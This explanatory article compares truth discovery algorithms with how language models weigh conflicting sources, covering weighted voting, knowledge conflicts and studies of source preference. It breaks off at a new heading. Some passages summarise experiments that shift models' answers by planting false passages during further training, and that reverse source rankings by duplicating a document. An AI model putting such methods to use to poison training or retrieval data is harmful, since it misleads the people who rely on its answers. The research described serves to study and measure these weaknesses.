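# How language models choose between conflicting sources, compared with truth discovery algorithms

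## What it means to choose between conflicting sources

Truth discovery is the task of working out which of several conflicting claims is correct, usually by estimating at the same time how reliable each source is. Computer scientists developed it to merge databases, websites and the answers of online workers, and some call it data fusion. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, face the same problem because there are contradictions in the text they learn from and in the documents that users and search tools give them. The models resolve most of these contradictions without stating how much weight they gave each source.

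A source is anything that makes claims, such as a website, a newspaper, a person, a crowd worker or a language model. A claim is one source's answer to one question, in a form that people can compare with other sources' answers.

### Five news sites and a town council

Suppose five news sites, S1 to S5, cover a fictional town council, and each answers the same seven yes/no questions, such as whether the council approved the budget and whether it sold the car park. The true answer to every question is yes.

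| Question | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | S5 | Majority vote | True answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes (4–1) | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes (4–1) | yes |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes (4–1) | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes (4–1) | yes |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes (4–1) | yes |
| 6 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes (4–1) | yes |
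| 7 | yes | yes | no | no | no | no (3–2) | yes |

Majority vote accepts the answer that most sources give and counts every source equally. It gets the first six questions right and the seventh wrong. A resident who had followed the sites for a while might trust S1 and S2 more than the other three, but majority vote doesn't take that into account.

Majority voting also fails on real data. In *A Survey on Truth Discovery*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2015) describe a Google search for the height of Mount Everest whose top results gave 29,035, 29,002 and 29,029 feet. The most frequent figure was 29,035, but they take Wikipedia's figure of 29,029 as true. They also cite an information-extraction task in which only one or two of 18 competing systems produced 62 percent of the true responses, which makes the majority a poor guide most of the time in a task like that.

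### If the reliabilities were known

Reliability is the probability that a source's claim is correct, within a stated subject and period. The qualification matters, because a site can be excellent on council budgets and careless about football. Imagine that somebody has audited the five sites and knows that on council matters S1 and S2 have reliability 0.9 and the other three 0.6. (The weaker sites' record in the table, four right out of seven, is close to that.)

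If the true answer to question 7 is yes, the chance of seeing this pattern of answers is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 0.052. If the true answer is no, the chance is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.002. The pattern is 24 times as likely if the answer is yes. If yes and no were equally likely beforehand, the probability of yes is 24/25, or 0.96, even though three of the five sites answered no.

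Logarithms turn this multiplication into a vote. A source of reliability r gets the weight

ln(r / (1 − r))

which is the log-odds of its being right: the natural logarithm of the probability for, divided by the probability against. S1 and S2 get 2.20 each and the other sites 0.41 each. Yes collects 4.39 and no collects 1.22, and the difference, 3.18, is the logarithm of 24. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit the rule to Nitzan and Paroush, who showed in 1982 that no other way of combining the answers has a lower probability of error, provided that two assumptions hold.

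One assumption, that yes and no are equally likely before anyone looks at the sources, is easy to correct. If only one council motion in five passes, the odds of 24 to 1 shrink to 6 to 1, and the probability of yes falls to 0.86. Berend and Kontorovich regard the other assumption, independence, as the truly restrictive one. Sources are independent if their errors are unrelated given the true answer, so sites that copy from each other violate this assumption.

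Under the formula, a source of reliability 0.5 is guessing and gets no weight. A source below 0.5 gets a negative weight, so its yes counts as evidence for no. Li and colleagues mention work that makes the same point, that a source is useless only when it guesses at random. One site at 0.9 outweighs five sites at 0.6. The reliability figures don't have to be very exact. With the weak sites at 0.6, yes wins question 7 as long as S1 and S2 are each at least 0.65.

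Over many questions, weighting the votes gives a moderate gain. With these reliabilities, the weighted vote is right 92.7 percent of the time and majority vote 87.7 percent. Reading S1 alone gives 90 percent, so here an equal vote among five sites is worse than one good site. Berend and Kontorovich also proved a bound on the weighted vote's error that shrinks as sources are added. The error is at most exp(−Φ/2), where Φ is the sum over all sources of (r − ½) × ln(r / (1 − r)). The bound is loose for a small panel, allowing a 39 percent error for the five sites when the true figure is about 7 percent. But it shows how little weak sources add, since one site at 0.9 contributes as much to Φ as 22 sites at 0.6.

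In practice, the reliabilities are unknown. An auditor could estimate them by counting how often each site was right on labelled questions, whose correct answers are already known. But S1 got seven out of seven right, so its estimated reliability is 1, and the formula gives it an infinite weight. Berend and Kontorovich note that when the reliabilities are unknown, no single decision rule is best for every value they might take. Labelled questions are also scarce for most questions worth asking.

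Source weight is how much a source's claim affects the final decision, whether or not anyone has written it down as a number. Li and colleagues use "source weight" and "source reliability" interchangeably, which is natural when an algorithm computes one from the other. Separating them helps when judging a language model, because reliability is a property of the site, and the model may still give a lot of weight to a careless one.

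### The unstated weighting in a language model

Developers train a language model by running an enormous amount of text through it and adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text. Later rounds of training adjust the same parameters so that the model favours answers that people or automatic graders rate highly. Parametric knowledge is what the finished model can answer from its parameters, with no document supplied. If the training text included the archives of the five sites, their claims probably left some trace in the parameters, but no step of training records how reliable S3 is.

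Training also freezes this knowledge, so a model cannot answer from its parameters about yesterday's news or a client's files (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*). The default remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, in which a search component fetches documents related to the question and the language model writes its answer using them. In older systems the designer fixed when and how the search runs, while in newer, agentic ones the model chooses whether to search, what to search for and how often. That choice is already a kind of weighting, since a site that the search never returns cannot influence the answer through retrieval.

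An experiment on contested questions suggests how strongly and irregularly models can weight sources. Triedman and Shmatikov (2025), in *MILLSTONE*, put neutrally worded questions on 107 contentious American issues to nine leading models of the time, together with human-written arguments from an Encyclopaedia Britannica website. They varied the mix: no arguments, equal numbers for each side, three against one, or one side only. With no arguments supplied, 38.6 percent of the combinations of model and issue already produced answers at least 95 percent in favour of one side. Supplied arguments still changed the answers on many issues, and an authoritative source could easily sway a model. Sometimes the arguments had no effect, and occasionally they backfired. Arguments solely against a TikTok ban made one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, 12 percent more favourable to the ban. The experiment shows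 that models do weight sources, that the weights differ between models, and that a user cannot work them out from the answer alone. It cannot show whether the weights were good ones, because most of these issues have no correct answer.

*Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of conflict by where the contradictory claims are found. Their location affects what an outsider can observe.

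A model's training data can contain texts that disagree, which leads to what Xu and colleagues call intra-memory conflict. An example is a model that was trained on all five sites' reports on question 7 and now answers with no document supplied. The usual symptom is that the model gives different answers when the same question is phrased differently. This symptom is not conclusive, because Xu and colleagues also list the method of picking words during generation and later edits to a model's stored facts among the causes. This is the least studied of the conflicts. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) counts only two notable earlier studies of it, and only one of the eleven test sets in the survey by Xu and colleagues addresses it.

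Researchers have most often studied context-memory conflicts, in which a supplied document contradicts what a model learned in training. Often the document is newer. Argentina's men were football world champions until Spain beat them in the 2026 final, and a model trained before the final should accept a document reporting the result. But a document can also be false or planted, and then the model should not adopt its claim. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 openly available models, with up to 32 billion parameters, a false statement such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. On average, the models returned the memorised capital 30 percent of the time. The rate was 7 percent for a company's headquarters and 58 percent for a country's official language.

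The results behind those averages varied a good deal. Larger models kept to the memorised answer more often, but the strength of the effect depended on the model family. Replacing the bare false statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) made all 31 models more likely to follow it. Changing only the wording of the question could move the rate of memorised answers by as much as 95 percentage points in one model (the paper's abstract puts the maximum at 80). Fouilhé and colleagues conclude that the balance between memory and document is not a stable property of a model. If they are right, a sentence like "this model trusts its documents" means little without the wording and the subject. Low rates of memorised answers can also mislead, because some of the smaller models could not identify who wrote the test books even without a conflict, and so had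 no memorised answer to give.

When a search returns the reports of all five council sites at once, the conflict is between supplied documents (inter-context conflict). This is the closest match to truth discovery, because every claim is supplied with its source. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) assembles 5,781 such cases, covering misinformation, outdated facts, ambiguity and three other types, and tests seven models on them. All fell short, and a consistent bias towards earlier evidence was a main obstacle. The direction of the bias may vary, since Triedman and Shmatikov cite a 2024 study by Su and colleagues in which larger models favoured later evidence. In either case, the order in which a search tool lists S1 to S5 can act as a source weight unrelated to reliability.

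### The explicit estimate

Alternatively, a truth discovery algorithm can compute the missing figures from the table of claims. It returns an answer for each question and a reliability score for each source. According to Li and colleagues, these methods share the principle that sources that often provide true information get high reliability, and information from reliable sources counts as true. This definition is circular, so the algorithms estimate answers and reliabilities together from the pattern of agreement. On the council questions, S1 and S2 have a better record than the other sources in the first six rows, which can be enough to overturn the three noes on question 7.

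The idea is older than the web. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each clinician's error rates from medical records when several clinicians may assess one patient and nobody knows the patient's true state. The original data were five anaesthetists' ratings of 45 patients' health before surgery, on a four-point scale (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023, *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*). The Dawid–Skene model, still in use, estimates both the patients' true categories and the raters' error rates from the ratings alone.

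It also gives each rater separate error rates for each true category instead of a single reliability figure. Pullin and colleagues illustrate why with five dentists reading X-rays. Four were very accurate on healthy teeth and less so on decayed ones, while the fifth was much better at spotting decay. The council example can't reveal this kind of difference because every true answer is yes. A careful site looks the same as one that prints yes whatever the council does, and only questions with a true answer of no could tell them apart.

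The problem came to the web later, when websites began to contradict each other too often for anyone to check by hand. In 2007, Xiaoxin Yin, Jiawei Han and Philip Yu published TruthFinder, an algorithm that scores websites and the facts they state together, using each score to update the other. Many variants followed, differing mainly in their assumptions, for example that a source is equally reliable on every question, or that no source copies from another.

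An explicit estimate may be wrong in a way that harms every answer at once, but people can inspect the number, check it against labelled questions and correct it.

### An order of work

Anyone building or judging a system that decides between sources can start with the language model, because it already weights sources whether or not anyone has examined how. This involves finding out how training has already shaped its weighting, measuring which sources it favours when documents disagree, and testing whether a source's track record changes its answer. The next step is to apply the explicit methods, which involves estimating reliability from agreement, turning ordinary documents into claims so that both approaches can run on the same data, and discounting reports copied from one another. The same calculations apply when the sources are language models. Someone must choose the standard for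 what counts as correct before relying on the estimates or giving them to a model that answers from documents, because a reliability of 0.9 means nothing without one. The last step is to check that model's credibility judgments.

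## Finding out what training has already decided

When a language model answers without a document, training has already resolved the contradictions in its training text, although no step of training checks which source is right. Training only adjusts the model to reduce a penalty for poor prediction, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

Suppose the training text contains the five council sites' answers to question 7, two "yes" and three "no", without the sites' names. If the model gives "yes" the probability p, the total penalty is −2 ln p − 3 ln(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.4. A model that fits this text perfectly therefore gives "no" a probability of 60 percent, and its most probable answer matches the majority vote. But the penalty counts every page separately, including copies. If two more pages reprint S1's "yes", the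 best-fitting probability of "yes" rises to 4/7 and the most probable answer changes to "yes", even though the reprints add no new evidence about the council.

If the site names stay in the text, the model can learn that "S1 reports" comes before a yes and "S3 reports" before a no, and the contradiction disappears. It returns when a user asks the question without naming a site, and the training penalty doesn't determine how the model should answer then. Researchers have studied three influences on the model's answer: how often each answer appears, whether the wrong answers follow a pattern that a model can learn, and whether the text contains cues to its source.

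### Scattered errors and consistent errors

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) held frequency fixed and varied the pattern of the errors. The main experiments used small models trained from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one version, the wrong solutions contained random errors. In another, all the wrong solutions to problems of the same type followed a single false rule.

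The usual test of such a model compares the probability of the correct solution with that of one wrong solution, which overstates the model's preference for the truth. If a problem has twelve possible wrong solutions, a model that has learned only that half of all solutions are wrong gives the correct solution 50 percent and each wrong one about 4 percent. The correct solution is then twelve times as likely as any one wrong solution, even though the model doesn't prefer correct solutions to wrong ones.

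Krestnikov's remedy is to add up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that the error generator could have produced:

aggregate share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(wrong) over every possible wrong solution)

Each problem appears once correctly and once incorrectly, so a model that only reproduces the training frequencies scores exactly 50 percent, no matter how many forms the error can take. A score of 50 percent therefore means the model has no preference for either version.

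With random errors, a model of 86 million parameters scored 59.0 percent. The usual measures gave higher figures. Comparing the correct solution with only the one error in the training text gave 77.6 percent, and counting how often the correct solution beat that error gave 87.4 percent. The model did prefer correct solutions, but these measures put the preference three to four times as far above 50 percent. Against a single false rule, the model showed no preference, scoring 48.8 percent, or 49.3 percent when the competing solutions were equally long.

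Three smaller models scored below 50 percent even against random errors, partly because the measure is flawed. A 3.5-million-parameter model trained with no false rule still put about a third of the probability on wrong solutions it had never seen. On a second set of problems, the preference appeared in models with at least 12 million parameters and reached 59.4 percent at 86 million.

Krestnikov originally explained the preference by compression, but later withdrew the claim. The idea was that a correct rule takes little space to store because it covers every problem, while random errors have to be memorised one by one, so training favours the truth as the shorter description. Two experiments seemed to support this, but neither raised the aggregate share. In the first, replacing a single false rule with two, chosen at random for each problem, raised the correct solution's success in paired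 comparisons from 47 to 79 percent, but only because the model divided its probability between two wrong answers. The aggregate share went from 47.9 to 47.8 percent. In the second, the false rules took more constants to store, and the aggregate share again did not rise. The paper keeps compression in its title and as the motivation for the work.

A later experiment points to predictability instead. The wrong solutions always came from the same kind of list, with about 17 or 18 possibilities per problem, and only the method of choosing among them changed. Sometimes the choice was random, and sometimes it depended on the last digit of a number in the problem, which a model can learn to look up.

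| Wrong solutions in the training text | Model size (parameters) | Correct solution's aggregate share |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 86 million | 59.0% |
| One false rule | 86 million | 48.8% |
| Random choice from the list | 418 million to 3.08 billion | 54.5–56.8% |
| One false rule | 418 million to 3.08 billion | 49.3–50.7% |
| Choice predictable from one digit | 418 million to 3.08 billion | 43.1–44.7% |

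The low share in the last row may mean only that the model was less confident of the correct solution, not that it preferred falsehood. When Krestnikov compared the correct solution with only the wrong one that the training text used, the correct solution still held 65.1 percent in a model of 474 million parameters. The result for single rules also has an unexplained exception. When one false rule altered only the first multiplication in a solution, the model favored the correct solution, at 55.6 percent.

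Frequency matters a lot when the error is consistent. When the false rule supplied 60 percent of the solutions, the models preferred the false solution in 72 percent of pairs, and when it supplied 80 percent, they preferred it in 90 percent of pairs. Random errors have less effect. With four random errors for every correct solution, the correct one received 36.1 percent of the probability, well above the 20 percent that frequency alone would give.

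For the council sites, this suggests that the true price of the car park has an advantage if four sites misprint it as four different figures, but not if all four forget to add the tax. Majority vote makes a similar distinction. Applying the arithmetic results to news is an extrapolation, though Krestnikov did find that models failed to filter out names that were replaced consistently in Wikipedia paragraphs (every "France" became "Japan"). Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, which are far larger.

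Popular misconceptions are consistent errors too, and further training does not steadily remove them. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes a test in which the prompt contains examples that are obviously true or obviously false, such as the claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. The model then has to judge common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. As training went on, models switched back and forth between sorting claims by truth and sorting them by plausibility.

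### Repeating a false claim to a trained model

Developers often update a finished model by training it further on recent text, which they call continual pre-training. The new text may contradict an answer the model has already learned. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) deliberately created such contradictions for four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They paired each of 52 well-established facts with a plausible false alternative, such as hockey players hitting a ball instead of a puck, and wrote both versions into passages in the style of encyclopedias, news, forums, social media and academic papers.

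When 10 percent of the passages were false, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9 percent of the time. The rate rose to 27 to 33 percent when half the passages were false, and exceeded 55 percent when at least 90 percent were, peaking at about 64 percent in the largest model. (The paper's abstract gives a rate above 55 percent for the whole range from 50 percent false upwards, which the detailed results don't support.) Roughly 25 to 35 percent of answers were unclear throughout. So repetition mostly replaced one definite answer with another, and a builder who watches for a rise in unclear answers could miss the change.

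A model also switched answers abruptly, after keeping the old one through a long stretch of training. With only false passages in training, its answers shifted visibly after about 1,000 steps. Answers about concrete, familiar facts shifted more than answers about specialised ones, which is worrying because people might assume that well-known facts are safest.

The further training contained only passages about the chosen facts, so these percentages can't be used to estimate how many false pages it would take to change an answer amid billions of others. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of frequency from that of cues to the source, because the true and false passages used the same five styles.

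### Cues to the source

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, did separate them. They invented 1,000 people, so the models had no earlier answers about them. Each person had two conflicting biographies in two different styles, with the same number of passages for each biography. The researchers trained the models further on these passages, then checked which version of a birth date, birthplace, university, subject or employer the models gave the higher probability.

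LLaMA-2 7B preferred facts from newspaper-style text to facts from novel-style text in 63.9 percent of comparisons, and to facts from social-media-style text in 60.7 percent. It had no clear preference between newspapers and scientific reports, and it preferred correct spelling to poor spelling in 59.5 percent of comparisons. The preference for newspapers over novels held even when the test sentences were written in the style of a novel, so the model was not just favoring text that matched the style of the test sentences. Pythia 6.9B, a model of similar size, preferred newspapers to social media in 77.3 percent of comparisons.

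Li, Cao and colleagues suspected that such preferences arise because models learn which features go with agreement. To test this, they put invented newspaper names in front of the biographies and added unattributed passages that supported one group of newspapers more often than the other. When both groups had equal support, the models showed almost no preference. As the support became more unequal, the models increasingly favoured the group that usually agreed with the majority, even about people with no supporting passage. The same happened when the only cue was whether a volume number was below or above 1,000.

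The same method could undo a preference from the original training. When support was balanced, newspaper style lost its advantage over novel style, and when nine in ten passages supported the novels, the advantage reversed.

This resembles a truth discovery algorithm, which also gives more weight to sources that agree with the rest. In both, a site that repeats a popular error will look more reliable than a careful site that contradicts it. In a language model, however, the weight exists only in how the parameters respond to a newspaper's name. Agreement can create these preferences in further training, but Li, Cao and colleagues lacked the resources to test whether it created the original ones.

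### Learning from a source's earlier usefulness

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov et al., 2024; first released in 2023) provided the first controlled evidence that models absorb more from a source that has proved useful. Meta-learning means learning how to learn, and it is implicit here because nobody designed the training to produce it.

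The experiment trained Pythia 2.8B further in two stages. The first stage used questions and answers about famous people under made-up aliases, such as xyz for Cleopatra, together with separate definitions that linked an alias to a name. Each definition began with one of two random six-character tags. Definitions with one tag always fitted the answers about the alias, while those with the other always gave a name that didn't fit, such as Socrates when all the answers about that alias ruled him out.

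The second stage introduced new aliases for new people, with definitions but no questions that could show whether the definitions were right. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues then asked about these aliases, the model's answers followed the definitions with the reliable tag more than those with the unreliable one. The effect was small but held up across 20 runs, each with new random tags, so it can't have come from anything the tags meant in the original training. The model had learned both sets of definitions about equally well as text, judging by the training loss, which was almost the same for both, but it used the reliably tagged ones more when answering questions.

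This can happen even when a source's record is imperfect. The difference shrank as the tags became less informative, and vanished when they carried no information. When the tags were right 95 percent of the time, a false definition with the reliable tag still influenced the model more than a true one with the unreliable tag, despite the evidence about those particular definitions.

The second stage also included definitions with a third tag that the model had never seen. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model unexpectedly did better on definitions with the unseen tag than on those with the reliable tag. They could not explain this result, and it reversed when they merged the two stages into one. We can safely conclude only that a useful source gained an advantage over a misleading one, and it is unclear whether it also gains one over an unknown source.

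The cause is also uncertain. One hypothesis is that the first stage leaves the parameters in a state where learning a reliable-looking definition also improves the answers to related questions. Measurements of the parameter updates are consistent with this. Training on more examples at a time weakened the effect, as the hypothesis predicts, but also made the model worse at everything else. The effect became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters in the Pythia family, and the researchers reproduced it in three other language models and in an image classifier.

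*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) describes a related test that looks more like a conflict between news sites. The researchers trained GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) on descriptions of 60 fictional chatbots. Two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, described each chatbot differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the text also contained unsourced descriptions that matched one outlet or the other. The researchers then asked the model about the remaining 20, for which it had only the two conflicting reports.

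| How often the unattributed descriptions matched TechNews | How often the model repeated TechNews on the other chatbots |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

The third row is the most informative. When two sources always disagree, the best policy is to follow the more reliable one every time, even if it is right only 75 percent of the time. The model came close to doing this. But if an answer sounds the same at 75 percent reliability as at 100 percent, the user can't tell how likely it is to be wrong. Neither outlet was more reliable in the last row, so the 60 percent there indicates roughly how noisy the results are. The model only had to recall a description in these tests. When Berglund and colleagues asked it to act as the more reliable outlet had described, the early results were inconclusive.

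Later work has supported parts of this picture. The experiments with invented newspapers in *Formality is Favored* also show that a model can learn to favour a named source because it agrees with other text. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) does not replicate either experiment, but suggests that in both the model infers that a source is reliable because this would explain the other things it has read. All of these experiments used small artificial texts, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues list real training data as the next thing to try. Nobody has shown that a model trained on the web gives a newspaper more weight because its past claims proved correct.

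### Training with web addresses attached

Most training text reaches the model without its web address. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the site's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90 percent of training. They left it out for the rest so that the model would also work without it. Their method, MeCo, is the closest thing to a test of source cues on ordinary web text. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 56.7 percent on ten standard tests, compared with 55.7 percent for one trained without domain names. Training without domain names took 50 percent more text to reach the same score as MeCo.

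Most of the benefit of including addresses seems to come from showing which documents belong together, rather than from teaching the model which sites to believe. In follow-up tests, replacing each address with a random string gave the same 56.7 percent as the real addresses, and replacing it with a short topic label written by another model gave 56.6 percent. Keeping only the ending, such as "org", gave 56.2 percent.

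A model trained with random strings could still have learned reliability, by working out that documents with a certain string tend to be useful, as it did with the random tags. Gao and colleagues offer this as one hypothesis. Their other is that grouping documents helps the model organise what it reads, even if it knows nothing about any group's quality. They tested neither. The addresses also let a user steer the finished model. On one test of common-sense questions, the model answered 60.9 percent correctly with the address of the trivia site factmonster.com in front of the prompt, and 53.6 percent with that of the message board 4chan. The model had therefore linked addresses with kinds of text, but the test didn't measure which site's claims prevail when the prompt names neither.

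The benefit may depend on the set-up. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters on a different collection and also found that full web addresses sped up training. Topic labels, format labels and a 0-to-5 score for educational quality did not. Adding the address raised the result on the standard tests from 46.7 to 47.8 percent when the prompt contained five worked examples, but made almost no difference without them. They could not reproduce MeCo's gain using MeCo's training schedule, perhaps because their data, models and tests were different. The quality score's failure suggests that attaching a rating to each document may not teach a model reliability, although educational quality and accuracy are different things.

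### Two answers in the same model

After training on contradictory text, a model may still contain both answers. *Where Knowledge Collides* looks for them inside four models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. A model processes text through a stack of layers, and researchers can translate the state after each layer into a provisional answer. Each model was trained on biographies of fictional people, half of whom had two biographies that disagreed about one fact, such as the person's university. A comparison model was trained on only one biography per person.

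In the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, the predictions of both versions became steadily more certain until about layer 40. After that, the comparison model kept converging on a single answer, while the other version's predictions became less certain. The conflict appeared in the last few layers of all four models. Churina and colleagues likewise found that their planted falsehoods took over mainly in the late layers.

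The researchers next tested whether intervening on a few components in these layers could change the answer. Amplifying up to 30 of the components that supported the alternative answer changed 84 to 99 percent of answers about the fictional people, but only 48 to 78 percent of answers about real facts from a collection called DynamicQA. They found no common mechanism that settled every conflict, though their search was too coarse to rule one out. They tentatively suggest that separate components retrieve the two answers, and that the wording of the prompt determines which answer gets the stronger signal. If so, asking a question once shows only one of the answers the model learned in training.

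### Questioning the finished model

Someone who has a finished model and no access to its training text can still learn a good deal in the following way.

1. Ask the question with no document and no search tool, in about ten wordings. Churina and colleagues used a direct question, a paraphrase, a sentence to complete, yes/no and true/false versions, multiple choice, a one-word answer, a short sentence, a structured data format and a version beginning "As of today". Repeat each wording several times if the model's output varies.
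2. If the system reveals token probabilities, add up the probability of every plausible wrong answer before comparing it with the correct one. Krestnikov's results show how misleading a single rival can be. The competing answers should also be about the same length, because longer strings tend to get lower probabilities.
3. Include labelled questions, and a few about events that never happened. A model that answers confidently about an invented council vote is guessing, and its answer about the real one may be a guess too.
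4. Supply a document that contradicts the model's usual answer, and ask again in the same wordings. Then do the same with a document that agrees, to see how much any document changes the result.

Testers need to vary the wording of the document as well as the question. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) expresses the same content in 19 types of phrasing. In the council example, a tester might compare "the council sold the car park" with "I'm fairly sure the council sold the car park".

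Test results also depend on which facts are used. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that, on DynamicQA, documents changed models' answers more easily for facts that never change than for facts that change regularly. Retrieval systems need the opposite, because they fetch documents largely to keep up with change. A test that uses only stable facts, such as capitals and chemical elements, would therefore make a model look more responsive to documents than it will be in use.

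If the model gives the same answer to every wording of the question, even when shown a document that contradicts it, the answer is firmly fixed by training, though it may be wrong. If the answer is the same across wordings but changes to match the document, the model has a default that retrieval can correct. If the answer changes with the wording, the cause may be ignorance of the subject rather than contradictory training text. The invented events help distinguish these two causes.

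These tests don't reveal which training source determined the model's answer. Suppose the model answers no to question 7 every time. The three sites that printed no may have outnumbered the other two. S3 may have written in a more formal style, or it may have agreed with other sites so often that its name acquired extra weight. Or a later round of training may have favoured cautious answers. Any of these would produce the same output, and if the model names S3 when someone asks where it learned the answer, that reply is also generated text, not a record of its training. Showing the model a contradicting document tests how much weight it gives to a document in its prompt, and adding a site's name tests how much weight it gives to a name shown with it. To find out what S3's articles contributed during training, a developer would have to train a second copy of the model without them and compare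 the answers.

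## Measuring which sources a model prefers

A tester can measure how much a source's name affects a model's choice by showing the model two contradictory documents with and without the names. The result is hard to interpret with real newspapers, because each has its own writing style and subjects, and the model may already know the facts. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) avoided these problems in *Whose Facts Win?* by inventing both the facts and the sources.

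### Invented facts and invented sources

Schuster and colleagues took 373 fictional people, buildings, products and other entities, each described in a table, and changed one fact at a time to an equally plausible alternative. This produced 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables. For example, Sarah Kim's date of birth might be 15 October 1986 in one table and 14 August 1987 in the other. They also invented sources of four types: government agencies (the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights), newspapers (the Hearthview District Daily Sun), social media users (@GrantedMortal7505) and private individuals with common American names.

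The model receives both tables and has to choose between two lettered answers. The researchers record the probability of each letter, once without sources and once with them. Their measure of source preference, SP, is the difference:

SP = P(answer | sources named) − P(answer | no sources named)

A positive SP means that naming the sources made this answer more likely, so its source had more influence than the rival source. "Preference" here means that shift in probability. Schuster and colleagues asked every question with the tables in both orders and averaged the results.

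Suppose a registry and a social media user disagree about Sarah Kim's birthday, and a model gives the registry's date these made-up probabilities:

| Position of the registry's table | No sources named | Sources named | SP |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.62 | 0.76 | +0.14 |
| Second | 0.40 | 0.50 | +0.10 |

The average SP is 0.12, or 12 percentage points. This model also favours whichever table comes first. A tester who always named the sources and used only one order might see 0.76 and conclude that the model strongly prefers registries, or see 0.50 and conclude that it has no preference.

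Position bias can still hide a preference for a source. If a model gives the first table a probability of 0.98 whatever it contains, attributing that table to a source the model prefers can raise the probability by at most 0.02. Schuster and colleagues found that models with a stronger position bias tended to show weaker source preferences, so they regard their estimates as conservative.

Converting the probabilities to log-odds, which Schuster and colleagues did not do, puts the model's preference on the same scale as the weights computed from known reliabilities. In the example, naming the sources moves the log-odds by 0.66 in one order and 0.41 in the other, or about 0.53 on average. For two sources with reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, like S1 and S3, the correct shift would be 1.79. A model that moved by only 0.53 would prefer the more reliable source but give it too little extra weight.

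### Government first, individuals last

The researchers tested 13 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, all open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters. All of them preferred a claim with a named source to one marked "No source available". Eleven of the 13 ranked government and newspapers above private individuals and social media users, and the combined ranking put government first and newspapers second.

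The size of a model's preferences matters as well as their order. For Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, whether a claim had a source mattered much more than which source it was. The model preferred a government agency's claim to an unattributed one by 29.6 points, but preferred it to a social media user's claim by only 3.4 points.

All the models also tended to prefer newspapers with a large circulation and social media users with many followers. The preference disappeared when the researchers presented the circulation figures as article numbers, so the models were not just reacting to large numbers. Personal details had weak effects, with most models slightly preferring older people, women and people with academic titles.

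Nothing in the tables shows which date is right, so a model could reasonably decline to choose. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered" and named no sources, seven of the 13 models gave that option less than 3 percent of the probability. The highest figure was 59 percent, for Qwen2.5 32B. Naming the sources changed this probability little for most models, and 11 of the 13 still ranked the sources in the same order as before.

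### Repetition can reverse the ranking

Schuster and colleagues then strengthened the case for the weaker source's answer. They tested three arrangements in which a government agency supported one answer and social media users supported the other.

| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in SP |
|---|---|
| In two identical tables, from two different users | 33.9 points |
| In two identical tables, from the same user | 30.0 points |
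| In one table, with two users named as its sources | 6.2 points |

All 13 models switched to the social media answer whenever the table appeared twice, even if both copies came from the same user. When two users shared one table, the models kept the government's answer. Majority vote would do the opposite because it gives each user one vote, whether or not the users are independent. In a retrieval system, fetching the same page twice could therefore decide the answer.

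Telling the models to assess the sources' credibility and disregard simple repetition helped, but only the largest Llama model returned to its original ranking. The researchers therefore tried further training on Gemma-3-4B. They kept the original model as a "teacher" and trained a copy, the "student", to give the same answers to a prompt with a repeated table as the teacher gave without the repetition. The training minimised

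0.2 × D(teacher, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher, student with repetition)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and the teacher never receives the repeated table. The larger term removes the effect of repetition, and the smaller one keeps the student's other answers close to the teacher's.

The training examples contained only newspapers and private individuals, while the test used government agencies and social media users. Combined with a prompt to consider credibility, the training reduced the effect of repetition by 79.2 percent (from 45.9 to 9.55 points) when a government claim conflicted with an unattributed one, and kept 72.5 percent of the original preference for the government. When the conflicting claim came from a social media user, the effect of repetition fell by 78.3 percent, while the preference for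 the government rose from 3.4 to 9.1 points.

These figures come from one small model and one table format. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that deleting duplicate tables would have worked just as well in their test. Duplicates are harder to handle in real search results, because copies are often reworded and deleting one can also remove evidence that a second source made the same claim.

### Asking a model whom it trusts

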